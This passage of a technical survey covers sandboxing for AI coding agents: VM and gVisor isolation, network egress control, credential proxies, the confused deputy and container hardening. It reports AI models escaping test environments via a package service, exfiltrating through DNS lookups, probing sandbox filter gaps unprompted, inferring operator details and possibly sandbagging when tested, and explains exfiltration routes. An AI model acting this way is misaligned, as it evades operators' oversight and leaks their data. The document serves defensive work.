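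The Sentry also has to imitate Linux, and it doesn't support every system call. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter sandbox, reports trouble with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls, and coding agents use such tools constantly. Compatibility has improved, and in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents, a web browser, the models and Docker inside gVisor. They point out that root in a gVisor sandbox has no administrator rights on the host. Perot and Chen both work on gVisor, and their demonstration tested compatibility without any attacks on the sandboxes.

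### Speed

*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured Firecracker and gVisor on one server, using a small web program. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) also timed Kata. Each paper presents a rival design, so its authors had a reason to make the other systems look worse, but the papers' figures are more comparable than those each project publishes about itself.

| Design | Measure | Result | Source and date |
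|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Start to first reply, booting Linux | 1,055 ms | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Firecracker | Start to first reply, from a snapshot | 69 ms | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Firecracker | Monitor's memory per VM | about 3 MB | Agache and colleagues, February 2020 |
| Firecracker | Web request, once running | 240 µs, 2.0 times an ordinary process | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 |
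| Kata Containers | Start-up | 1.9 s (Docker: 0.57 s) | *Goldilocks Isolation*, January 2025 |
| Kata Containers | Monitor's memory per VM | 3 MB (Firecracker), 13 MB (Cloud Hypervisor) or 131 MB (QEMU) | Agache and colleagues, February 2020 |
| Kata Containers | Throughput in a nested VM | up to 4.3 times lower | Wu and colleagues, May 2026, from earlier work |
| gVisor | Start to first reply | 161 ms | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 |
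| gVisor | Peak memory at 8.6 requests a second | 151 MiB for all sandboxes together | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 |
| gVisor | Web request, once running | 387 µs, 3.2 times an ordinary process | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 |

Agache and colleagues, who designed Firecracker, report a start-up time of under 125 ms, far below the 1,055 ms in the table. They used a stripped-down kernel and no network card, and they stopped timing when the guest began to run application code, whereas Segarra and colleagues waited for a reply over the network. The kernel may account for much of the rest of the difference, since Agache and colleagues found that Ubuntu's standard kernel adds 900 ms, partly because it searches for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have.

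A one-second delay in starting a VM hardly matters for most agents. In a test by Abdollahi and colleagues, an agent's tasks took 86 seconds on average, including 66 seconds waiting for the model. The delay becomes serious if the harness starts a new VM for every command. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python program that runs for 50 ms, which is less time than it takes to restore Firecracker from a snapshot. Using one VM per task avoids these repeated delays, as long as the operator discards the VM before the next task.

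A snapshot is a saved copy of a running VM. Segarra and colleagues note that a snapshot is safe to share between customers only if it contains no customer's code and no state influenced by that code. The guest must also reseed its random number generator after each restore, because two VMs restored from the same snapshot might otherwise generate the same secret key.

### The memory cost of 1,000 agents

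If each agent gets a VM with 2 GB of memory, as Abdollahi and colleagues gave theirs, a thousand agents need 2,000 GB before counting the monitors. By the table's figures, Firecracker's monitors add 3 GB, Cloud Hypervisor's 13 GB and QEMU's 131 GB. All three setups need six servers with 384 GB each, like the one in Amazon's tests. Firecracker's small size matters more for Lambda, where a function may use only 128 MB and a QEMU monitor would double the memory needed.

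Kata also runs its management program in each guest VM. Kata Containers (2022) reports cutting this program's memory use from 11 MB to 300 KB, which saves about 10.7 GB across a thousand VMs.

Operators can save much more memory by allocating more than they have, because most VMs use only part of their allotment at any moment. Amazon has run Lambda with up to ten times as much memory allocated as available. At that ratio, the agents' 2,000 GB would require only 200 GB of physical memory, and the choice between monitors that use 3 GB in total and ones that use 131 GB would matter again.

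Agents are poorly suited to such a high ratio. Wu and colleagues cite measurements of agents whose memory use jumped to 15.4 times its average within a second or two. Agache and colleagues note that the method works when workloads are unrelated, since copies of one application tend to peak together. A thousand agents attempting the same test could all peak at once, and the host would run short of memory even though every VM stayed within its limit.

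The host also can't easily detect which memory a guest has stopped using. For speed, it often allocates memory in 2 MB blocks, and it can't easily reclaim a block that is partly in use. Wu and colleagues found that, in coding tasks with Claude Code, these blocks took up an average of 23.3% more memory than 4 KB blocks would have. gVisor has an advantage here because the Sentry can report freed memory directly to the host.

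### SideKernel and the people who use no sandbox

These designs help only people who use them. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these users, 26 (38.2%) currently ran the agent in an isolation environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so. Of the 35 who never had, 21 had not considered it and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort.

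Prasakis recruited through personal contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security. The share of developers in general who have used a sandbox is therefore probably lower. But 7 of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so some respondents counted as never having used a sandbox may have had one switched on. Prasakis treats the results as an informal signal, which seems right for a sample this small.

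Current and former users complained mostly about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. SideKernel is a VM for Apple computers designed to remove these problems. It starts with the current project folder already shared, copies in the user's Claude Code add-ons and keeps the login credentials in a program outside the VM. This convenience adds risk, because the agent can alter or delete anything in the shared folder, and any network service it starts automatically becomes reachable from the host. Prasakis lists these risks and says that SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

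Prasakis sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies:

- In shared-kernel sandboxes, such as containers, Seatbelt and Landlock, the host's kernel enforces the limits on the agent's processes.
- In language-specific sandboxes, the boundary is inside the software that runs programs in a particular language or format, such as the Java virtual machine.
- In separate-kernel sandboxes, such as Firecracker, Kata and SideKernel, a hypervisor stands between the agent's kernel and the host.

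gVisor does not fit neatly, since each sandbox has its own kernel but that kernel is a program on the host's. The sorting is still useful, because it tells a buyer which component to ask about. It is not a ranking of products. Prasakis considers containers weaker than small VMs, but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the answer depends on the threat model and on how well somebody built the particular sandbox.

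### Airlock

A VM protects the host, but the program that enforces the agent's network and file rules needs protection too. If it runs in the agent's VM, an agent that becomes root there can switch it off or alter its logs. It can run on the host instead, but then an agent that compromises the host also compromises the program. Abdollahi and colleagues consider this a practical danger because agents have already escaped from both containers and VMs.

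The Airlock design uses two confidential VMs. The processor and its firmware protect a confidential VM's memory even from the host's kernel and hypervisor. The agent works in one VM, and the other, the Airlock VM, holds the rules, the real credentials and the logs. The agent's VM can reach the outside only through two devices, one for files and one for network connections, and the Airlock VM operates both.

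When the agent opens a connection, the request goes to the Airlock VM, which checks the destination against the owner's rules. If the rules allow it, the Airlock VM makes the connection itself and replaces the agent's fake password with the real one. File requests go through a similar check. A log of both kinds of request goes to an append-only ledger on another company's servers, and a new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record. Even an agent that broke into the Airlock VM could not erase records already in the ledger.

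Even an agent that fully controlled its own kernel and the host would still have to get past these checks. The owner instead has to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM. That software includes a file server that handles the agent's requests, a kind of complexity that Firecracker's designers chose to avoid. A flaw in the server could expose the credentials and stop the rules from being enforced. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of services that the rules allow and don't claim to close every covert channel.

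The tests consisted of twelve tasks, each run six times. Airlock raised the average time per task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%, and adding the ledger raised it to 95.0. Work on the machine, excluding the model and remote services, took 33% longer. No commercial processor yet had the Arm features that the design needs, so the tests used a development board that imitates them in software. The measured slowdowns are therefore approximate, and the tests provide little evidence of how well the real hardware would withstand an attack.

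### A perfect VM with an open network

Even a VM whose processor, hypervisor and monitor have no flaws can let an agent leak data. For example, the VM might hold a company's customer list for the agent to summarise and have an unrestricted internet connection. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in a web page to send the list to a stranger's server, the guest kernel opens the connection and the monitor passes the data to the host's network card, both as designed. The host is unharmed, but the stranger has the list, and deleting the VM will not get it back. The agent could also use the connection to attack other organisations, as in Anthropic's July 2026 case.

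Prasakis distinguishes a sandbox's "south" boundary with the host from its "north" boundary with every other machine. A hypervisor protects the south boundary, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending out a stolen customer list, because it handles the list as ordinary traffic for an emulated network card. SideKernel leaves the north boundary open until the user turns on a switch that blocks everything except the connection to Claude.

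Tracekit Box goes further by giving the VM no network card. All traffic has to pass through a program on the host, which checks each destination and refuses any that is neither on the owner's allowlist nor approved by a person. The program would refuse a connection to the stranger's server unless somebody had approved it. Ghosh acknowledges that the program controls which servers the agent contacts, but not what the agent sends them. If an approved service fetches files from elsewhere on request, as some software download services do, the agent could still pass the list on through that service.

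## The access a sandbox leaves open

Complete isolation would stop an agent from leaking data through an approved service, but as Lampson pointed out in 1973, a completely isolated program can do very little. An agent that repairs software needs the project's files, tools to build and test the code, and the third-party packages the project depends on. It usually also needs a connection to its model and a credential for at least one service. Because the owner has granted all this access, the agent can misuse it without bypassing any of the sandbox's restrictions.

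Ghosh notes that a coding job needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back the work, and that an agent can do harm through each of them. Data can leave over the network, an agent that can read a key can send it to anyone, and the returned work may change files that nobody has reviewed.

An agent's tools may also be able to reach things that its own commands can't. General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, can install "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a job and may come with their own programs. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer over a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Reading a skill before installing it helps, but the model decides which tools to use only at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions from one run to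 the next. Owners can limit the risk by removing tools the task doesn't need and keeping any program that comes with a skill inside the sandbox.

### Network access

Owners have four main options for controlling egress, which they often combine:

- **No egress:** The sandbox has no route to any other machine. This is the easiest option to check, but everything the task needs must be inside before the agent starts.
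- **An allowlist:** The sandbox may contact only the destinations on a list.
- **A filtering proxy:** A program outside the sandbox makes connections for the agent. It can enforce an allowlist, and some proxies also examine each request, for example to permit downloads from a site but refuse uploads.
- **A local package mirror:** A server on the owner's network holds copies of software packages, so the agent can install them without reaching the internet.

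If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as it does with the Inspect toolkit, it can contact the model while the agent's commands run inside with no network access. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototype tools that run every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) in a Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts that the user allows.

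Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can see which host a program requests but not what it sends. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox works this way. Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that allowing a broad domain, such as a large code-hosting site, can let data leak out. A program may also be able to name an allowed host while connecting to another. The gateway from Apache Magpie, an open-source project, also checks only the host, and its documentation calls this the right model for owners who don't want to intercept encrypted traffic. A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules, but some programs don't work with one. Such a proxy also handles every password and file in readable form, so a flaw in it does more damage.

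A proxy can restrict an agent's network access only if the agent can't bypass it. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a design in which the firewall drops all outgoing traffic except what passes through the proxy. The rule also has to cover every program the agent starts. InfoQ (2026) reports that on Windows, Codex runs commands under dedicated user accounts, so firewall rules can control the network access of everything those accounts run.

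Name lookups are an easily overlooked way for data to leave a sandbox. Before a program connects to another machine by name, its computer requests that machine's numerical address from other servers, and the request can carry data. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot this way because the network filter didn't cover lookups. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's sandbox, does lookups on the host machine, and only for names that are on the allowlist or that a person has approved. It also blocks connections to private network addresses and to the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a cloud machine can obtain its settings and sometimes its credentials, even if the allowlist includes them.

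The network filter may be flawed. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filter that could let an agent send data to destinations outside the allowlist. Owners should therefore keep the filter up to date and test both that forbidden connections fail and that permitted ones work.

It is hard to know in advance which destinations a task needs. Microsoft's service for hosting agents can first record an agent's outgoing calls in an audit mode and then enforce a policy (Imam, 2026, *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*). The recording is only a draft of the allowlist, because the owner may not want some of the recorded calls. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.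 Tracekit Box holds an unlisted connection for up to two minutes while it waits for a person's answer. It also caps how many requests can be waiting at once, so an agent can't overwhelm the reviewer.

### Direct and transitive access

An allowlist describes an agent's direct access, meaning the machines the sandbox can contact itself. The agent also has transitive access to whatever it can reach through those machines. For example, if an owner allows only a download service, and that service fetches files from any address a caller names, the agent can use it to send requests, which can carry data, almost anywhere.

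Tracekit Box's ready-made allowlist for the Go programming language includes a service like this, which fetches a package from whatever host the package's name specifies. An agent could use it to send project data to a domain it chooses. Ghosh says the only fix is a smaller allowlist. Large code-hosting sites pose a related problem because anyone can open an account there. An allowlist entry for such a site covers strangers' projects as well as the company's, and a proxy can tell them apart only if it reads the requests.

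A service may also relay requests because of a flaw rather than by design. An agent that takes over the service gains all of its connections. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through a package service that they were allowed to use. Owners can find this kind of access by listing what every permitted service can contact, and can then restrict the service's egress too. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) recommends that each service behind an allowlist require its own authorisation and narrow credentials, so that it doesn't trust a request merely because it came from the sandbox.

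Package mirrors raise the same concern because many of them fetch missing packages from the internet on request, which gives the agent indirect internet access. A mirror that the owner fills in advance, and that has no route to the internet while the agent runs, can't forward the agent's requests there. The owner can also choose which package versions it holds, which reduces the risk of installing a malicious package. However, someone has to add each new package to the mirror.

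### The confused deputy

A service that relays an agent's requests poses an old security problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from around 1977 at the computing company Tymshare. The company had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would store debugging output. The compiler also had special permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

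A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own authority on another's behalf. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from its special permission, but no way to specify which to use for a given file.

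Hardy points out that the compiler's code for debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. (Linux uses the same word for the separate parts of root's privileges.) The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such capability to pass on.

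An agent can use a deputy or be one. When it asks a download service or a tool outside the sandbox to do something, that program is the deputy and should check the agent's permissions as well as its own. When the agent reads a stranger's web page, the agent is the deputy, because it holds the user's authority and may use it as the page instructs. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will increase the number of such deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy. Capabilities limit what a stranger can get an agent to do, but an agent with the right to edit one file can still make the edit a stranger wants to that file.

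### Read-only, copied and shared folders

The owner can give an agent files in three ways. A read-only folder lets the agent read the originals but not change them, which suits reference documents and test data. A copied folder lets the agent change anything in the copy, but the originals don't change until the owner accepts the edits. A writable shared folder lets an error or a malicious edit reach the host before anyone reviews it.

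None of the three keeps the contents secret from the agent. An agent that can send data out can leak a read-only customer list as easily as a writable one. Claude Code Docs pairs file limits with network limits because an agent without a network limit can send out private keys, and one without a file limit may be able to change the system to give itself network access. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, so turning on its network access exposes far more than the project's files.

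Copying lets the owner leave things out. Tracekit Box copies the project's current files but not its version history, and it skips file types that usually hold passwords or keys. It also won't start if the copy contains the value of a secret the owner has registered, but an unregistered password in an ordinary source file would still get through.

### Programs that later use the agent's files

Changes that an agent makes in a copied or shared folder may reach programs outside the sandbox. For instance, a company's build server may automatically test and publish whatever is in the repository, which holds a project's code and its history. If the agent has edited the server's instructions, the server carries them out with its own credentials. The server is then a confused deputy, though it may act hours after the agent has stopped. The boundary therefore has to include any outside program that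 runs the agent's files or takes instructions from them.

Tracekit Box returns the agent's work as a patch, a file listing the changes, and requires explicit consent before it will alter certain kinds of files:

- instructions for build servers and other automation
- files that control how the version-control software behaves
- settings for editors and development tools, and for the next run of Tracekit Box itself
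- files that usually hold credentials

The settings for Tracekit Box matter because an agent that could edit them might give its successor a wider allowlist. Ghosh also addresses the subtler problem that two programs may parse the same patch differently. A patch could then pass the check as harmless but make a different change when applied. Tracekit Box rejects any patch that it parses differently from the standard version-control software, and then writes the approved files itself.

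A list of sensitive files solves only part of the problem, because people also run ordinary source code. A developer who tests the agent's code on an unprotected laptop gives that code the developer's full access. Ghosh's example for a code-hosting service splits the work into three jobs so that no job can both run the agent's code and publish it. The agent works in a sandbox and can use a model key, a separate job runs the finished code without any secrets, and the job that can write to the repository doesn't run any of the repository's code.

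### Credentials

A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves to a service that a caller is allowed to do something. Leaving a credential in a sandbox is riskier than leaving a file there, because anyone with a copy can use it from another machine after the sandbox is gone.

Defenders reduce this risk first by limiting the key. A short-lived key expires soon after the task should have ended, though an attacker who steals it and acts within minutes can still use it. A narrowly scoped key permits only specific actions on specific resources, such as reading one repository. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes using both limits for an agent that works on live systems, along with human approval for some actions. After a year of use, the agent's developers concluded that such restrictions were not enough on their own, and that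 the agent might bypass any control it could inspect or influence.

A stronger design, like Airlock's, keeps the real key out of the agent's reach. Docker's current sandbox product for agents does this with a proxy on the host, according to Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*. Ghosh's October 2026 paper on Tracekit Box explains the process in detail:

1. The owner gives the key to a program on the host and specifies the exact servers that may receive it, as well as the one part of a web request that may contain it.
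2. Inside the VM, the agent sees only a placeholder, which is a random string that no service accepts.
3. The agent's software uses the placeholder as if it were the key.
4. The proxy on the host checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request.
5. If the reply contains the key, the proxy removes it before passing the reply to the agent.

When the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. By default, the proxy decrypts only traffic to servers that are meant to receive a key, so a placeholder might leak to another permitted server, but it would be useless there.

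Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents theft of the key but not misuse. While the VM is running, the agent can do anything through the proxy that the key allows, such as deleting a repository if the key has that permission. The proxy acts as a deputy, applying the owner's authority to requests the agent has written. The key therefore still needs narrow permissions.

Most of the evidence for Tracekit Box shows that it behaves as specified. It passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which included delivering a key to the right server and blocking a placeholder in the wrong part of a request. Ghosh also found and fixed nine flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs. The worst could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the log showed the approved one. Because the proxy holds everyone's keys, it deserves more scrutiny than almost any other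 part of the system. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet put a capable agent inside Tracekit Box and told it to escape.

### Separation between runs

Operators often run many agents at once and want them to be independent, for example when each takes the same test. Separate VMs don't guarantee this. If two agents can write to the same folder, database or package store, one can read what the other leaves there. A test result may then reflect an answer left by an earlier run, and a hidden instruction that misled one agent can spread to the rest.

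Two agents that share an account on an outside service can see the same documents and messages, even if they share no storage on the owner's machines, because the service identifies them by account and not by sandbox. The operator can't tell from the service's logs which agent did what, and can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling the other's. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism suggests giving each run its own account, or at least its own key with access only to its own area.

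Logs can also connect separate runs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that storing the logs and performance records of all agents in one place creates a single point from which data about the whole fleet can leak. The sandbox should be able to add to such a store but not read it.

Tracekit Box gives every job a new VM with its own proxy and placeholders, and discards whatever the agent wrote outside the project folder. Two jobs could still exchange data through an outside site that both are allowed to write to. Operators can test for such links by having one job leave a harmless marker everywhere it can write, then searching for the marker from another job. Jobs can't exchange data this way through a shared package store if they can only read it and their requests don't change its contents.

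### What a sandboxed agent can infer about its operator

An agent can also learn things from a sandbox that nobody meant to disclose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described an experiment on this in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published on 20 April 2026. Researchers put OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's platform and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside connections except those to internal proxies for language models.

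The agent found five kinds of information:

- **The organisation:** AISI's name appeared in network settings and in the certificates that servers use to identify themselves.
- **The operator:** A username in the container's network settings allowed the agent to infer an employee's full name.
- **The cloud provider:** Hardware identifiers and version numbers revealed the provider and the type of machine.
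- **The internal architecture:** The agent's own configuration files showed how AISI routes and authenticates requests to models.
- **Research activity:** A model service returned the names of over a thousand customised models, from which the agent worked out a timeline of AISI's research.

The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. They added a proxy that showed the agent only dummy keys and addresses, but the agent could still connect to services directly, and it identified AISI again. *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026) reports that the researchers then blocked direct connections and allowed only the requests the agent needed to get text from a model, which hid the list of models. They had also replaced identifying names in the network settings with generic ones.

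A VM would have hidden only some of this. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five sandbox products using 28 checks for details about the host. The product based on ordinary containers revealed ten. Of the three that use small VMs, two revealed none and one revealed the processor's name because of a default setting. But a VM doesn't remove an employee's name from a settings file or shorten the list that a permitted service returns. To find these, operators have to search the sandbox as the agent would.

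AISI gives two reasons for concern. An agent that has to use outside services could put what it has learned into its requests, either on its own or because of a hidden instruction. An agent that realizes it is being tested may also behave differently, or even do badly on purpose to seem less capable. OpenClaw did conclude that it was being evaluated. Removing every clue may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. The experiment doesn't show how often agents look for such information unprompted, because the researchers asked OpenClaw to look.

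### Minimum access for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a failing test in a private repository, and the fix requires newer versions of two public packages. The agent's harness runs outside the sandbox. The following access should be enough:

| Need | Access to grant | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A copy of this repository's current files | Other repositories, the developer's home folder, files that hold credentials |
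| Build and test tools | Tools installed in the sandbox in advance | Control of the container or VM software, tools with access outside the sandbox |
| Packages | Read access to a local mirror that already holds both packages | Public package sites, any ability to make the mirror fetch something |
| Model | None from inside the sandbox, since the harness makes the connection | The model key |
| Repository credential | None, since a program outside makes the copy and submits the result | The right to read or change the repository directly |
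| Storage | A temporary disk that the owner deletes afterwards, with limits on disk space and memory | Folders, caches and accounts that other runs can write to |
| Returning the work | A patch, which a person reviews | Changes to automation or settings files without explicit consent |

The agent needs neither a credential for the private repository nor internet access for the public packages, because programs outside the sandbox can do the work that requires them before the agent starts or after it stops. If the company has no mirror, it can install the packages during a setup phase and then switch off the network, as the cloud version of Codex does.

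If the agent turns out to need a third package, the installation will fail, and the agent should report this so that a person can decide whether to add the package to the mirror. Granting general internet access for one download would be quicker, but it would also let the agent send out the company's source code.

This strict setup still leaves two kinds of access open. The harness sends parts of the source code to the model's provider, so the company must be willing to share that code. The patch may also contain a harmful change in ordinary code, which checking the patch against a list of sensitive files won't catch. The company should run the patched code in another sandbox, with no secrets and no network access, before anyone runs it on a normal machine. A reviewer still has to read the change before it goes into the product.

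## Common weaknesses in sandbox setups

Even when a company decides item by item what its agent can access, the sandbox may not enforce all of those limits. Somebody may have set the sandbox up too loosely, missed an update or changed a setting months later. Most of these weaknesses are older than AI agents, and official guidance on containers already covers them.

*Application container security guide* by Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017), also known as SP 800-190, is a general guide from the US standards agency NIST. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* by Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) summarises it as calling for protection at six levels: the image, the registry that stores images, the orchestrator that starts and manages containers, the container itself, the host's operating system and the hardware. The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), from the US security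 agencies NSA and CISA, covers clusters, which are groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes benchmarks, which are checklists of settings for particular products. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, covers AI agents specifically.

Container guidance is mostly written to protect a known program from attack. NSA and CISA expect threats from compromised software supply chains, remote attackers, and insiders such as administrators and users. They say that attackers often first manage to run code inside a container, by exploiting the application there. An agent runs code in the container from the start, so measures meant to limit the damage of a break-in become the main defence. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security,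 recommends treating the agent as an insider because it has an insider's access, whether or not it is malicious.

| Weakness | Assumption that fails | Why a busy team makes it | How a defender detects it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess privilege | The program won't use rights it doesn't need | A broad grant makes an error message go away | Compare each container's rights and shared folders with its task | Remove the extra rights, and refuse to start containers that break the rules |
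| Exposed management interface | Only administrators' tools will use the interface | A tool needs to start containers, or the platform supplies access by default | Check from inside the sandbox which control interfaces and credentials are within reach | Remove the access, or give the agent a separate service in its own VM |
| Known flaw left unpatched | Nobody will use the flaw before the next update | Updates interrupt work and sometimes break tools | Scan both images and hosts, and track how long fixes have been waiting | Update by a deadline, with a substitute protection in the meantime |
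| Flaw not yet known | The boundary works as documented | Nothing looks wrong, and no scanner reports anything | Watch for refused requests and unexpected effects | Nothing closes it in advance, but a second boundary can limit the damage |
| Drift | A setup that passed its check is still the same | Each change is small and has a good reason | Compare live settings with an approved copy, and test before every run | Rebuild from the approved copy, and put expiry dates on exceptions |

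### Excess privilege

NSA and CISA note that many container services run as root by default, even when the application doesn't need it. Teams then add more permissions. When a tool fails for lack of permission, the quickest fix is to grant more than it needs. The extreme case is a privileged container, which lacks most of the usual restrictions. *Towards Improving Container Security* (2021) describes cases in which people drop the protections entirely to make deployment easier. The missing protections are easy to overlook because the software still works.

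A checklist finds most of these grants. Wazuh, whose software scans systems for security problems, lists the relevant checks from the CIS Docker benchmark. They prohibit privileged containers and access to sensitive host folders, and require restricted capabilities and, where applicable, AppArmor or SELinux rules. Kubernetes can also enforce such rules before a container starts. Its admission controllers refuse any request that breaks them, so developers can't skip the check. NSA and CISA recommend refusing containers that run as root or share the host's process list, network or folders.

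Some of this advice is hard to apply to agents. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend listing the system calls that each container may make, based partly on the type of application inside. But an agent that edits a spreadsheet and later compiles a program has no fixed type. NSA and CISA recommend read-only file systems where possible, because an intruder who can write files can download scripts and alter the application. But coding agents often need to write files and install packages. The guide allows for this by making only certain folders writable. A team can also keep a separate configuration for each kind of task, so that an agent editing a spreadsheet doesn't have the permissions needed for compiling. The list of forbidden system calls is easier to apply to agents, since few tasks require loading code into the kernel or rebooting the host.

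Teams that run many agents on Kubernetes can sort containers into "namespaces", which share a name with the kernel feature but don't isolate anything by default. Containers in different Kubernetes namespaces can communicate without restriction until somebody writes a rule limiting their traffic. A team that gives each test run its own namespace may therefore wrongly think the runs can't reach each other. NSA and CISA recommend refusing all traffic by default, with exceptions for the connections a task needs.

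An agent can start so many processes that the host runs out of process IDs, even if the agent stays within its memory limit. The host's own management services then can't run. Kubernetes has a separate limit on process IDs.

### Exposed management interfaces

Docker's background service accepts commands through a local connection called a socket. A process in a container that can reach this socket effectively has full control of the host, according to a US defence configuration standard reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024). The process doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because the service carries out the process's commands with root privileges, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

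According to the same standard, containers don't have this access by default, so somebody has to add it. Tenable's *5.32 Ensure that the Docker socket is not mounted inside any containers* reproduces the CIS benchmark's rule against adding it, and lists the rule's impact on normal work as "None". That is right for a typical web application, which never starts a container, but not for an agent that builds and tests software that runs in containers. A team whose agent is stuck has a real reason to make an exception. A safer exception is to run a second container service inside the agent's own VM. The agent can then start any container, but control of that service gives it access only to what is already in the VM.

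By default, Kubernetes gives each pod an account for communicating with the cluster's control software and places the account's secret token inside the pod. NSA and CISA point out that many applications never need the token, and that an intruder who finds it can use it to compromise more of the cluster. They advise administrators to leave the token out where possible and otherwise to restrict what the account may do. An ordinary application would probably leave an unused token alone, but an agent that lists its files to see what it has to work with will find the token and may try it.

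Reading the configuration should reveal both kinds of exposure. Testing from inside the sandbox is still worthwhile because it also covers access that another product added.

### Known flaws left unpatched

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that the old version has a flaw, and a team that delays the update risks being attacked through it. Teams may be tempted to wait because updates interrupt work and break tools. Testers have another reason to wait, since changing software partway through a series of tests can make the results hard to compare.

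NSA and CISA recommend updating promptly, scanning regularly and removing unused components. Under NIST's approach, developers build and test a new image, then replace the running container instead of repairing it. Chandramouli and colleagues observe that this makes developers largely responsible for security work that an operations team used to do, and requires the two groups to coordinate much more closely.

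Flaws in the host's kernel are easy to miss because a container image contains no kernel, so scanning the image won't detect them. Developers may rebuild and scan their images every week, with clean results each time, while the containers run on a host whose kernel nobody has updated for a year. The sandbox's owner has to scan the host separately, along with the hypervisor and any proxy that enforces the network rules.

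Scanning an image also reveals little about what an agent installs after the container starts. If all packages come from a local mirror, the owner can scan the mirror as well. CoSAI's proposed standard for everything that isolates the agent is no known exploitable vulnerabilities, a measured deadline for updates, and a named compensating control wherever an update must be delayed.

Teams can also repeat well-known mistakes. CoSAI describes a test of nine frontier models in a hardened sandbox whose system-call filter had a gap. The builders had missed it despite a decade-old warning in the kernel's documentation about that mistake, but some of the models found it without being told to look. Newer models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find the gap, and CoSAI thinks safety training may be the reason. It advises against relying on this, because such training varies between companies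 and further training can remove it.

### Flaws not yet known

A sandbox owner who relies on a single boundary assumes that it works as documented and has no evidence otherwise until something gets through. Scanners can't help because they look for already reported flaws. The flaw may also be outside the container or VM, as when OpenAI's models exploited a package service in July 2026.

Owners can limit what an agent can gain from a flaw in the sandbox. NSA and CISA rate hypervisor isolation as more secure than ordinary container isolation. Removing services that the task doesn't need reduces the number of places where a flaw could occur, and credentials that expire quickly are less useful to an agent that takes them.

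An agent searching for a way through the sandbox will probably be refused many times before it finds one, so its attempts may be visible even if the flaw isn't. CoSAI recommends alerts for refused system calls, blocked connections, and attempts to reach management interfaces or alter the sandbox's own configuration. The records have to be stored where the agent can't write. In Kubernetes, audit logging is off until an administrator turns it on.

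The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs are large and often repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. A person can review a short list of refused actions much more easily than a record of everything the agent did.

### Drift

The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid friction, the organisation grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because the activity appears to be a trusted agent's routine work.

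Sandbox restrictions usually loosen through routine exceptions. Someone adds a site to the allowlist for one job, shares a folder to track down a bug, or disables a rule that broke a build. The exception then stays because people get no credit for removing it and may break something if they do.

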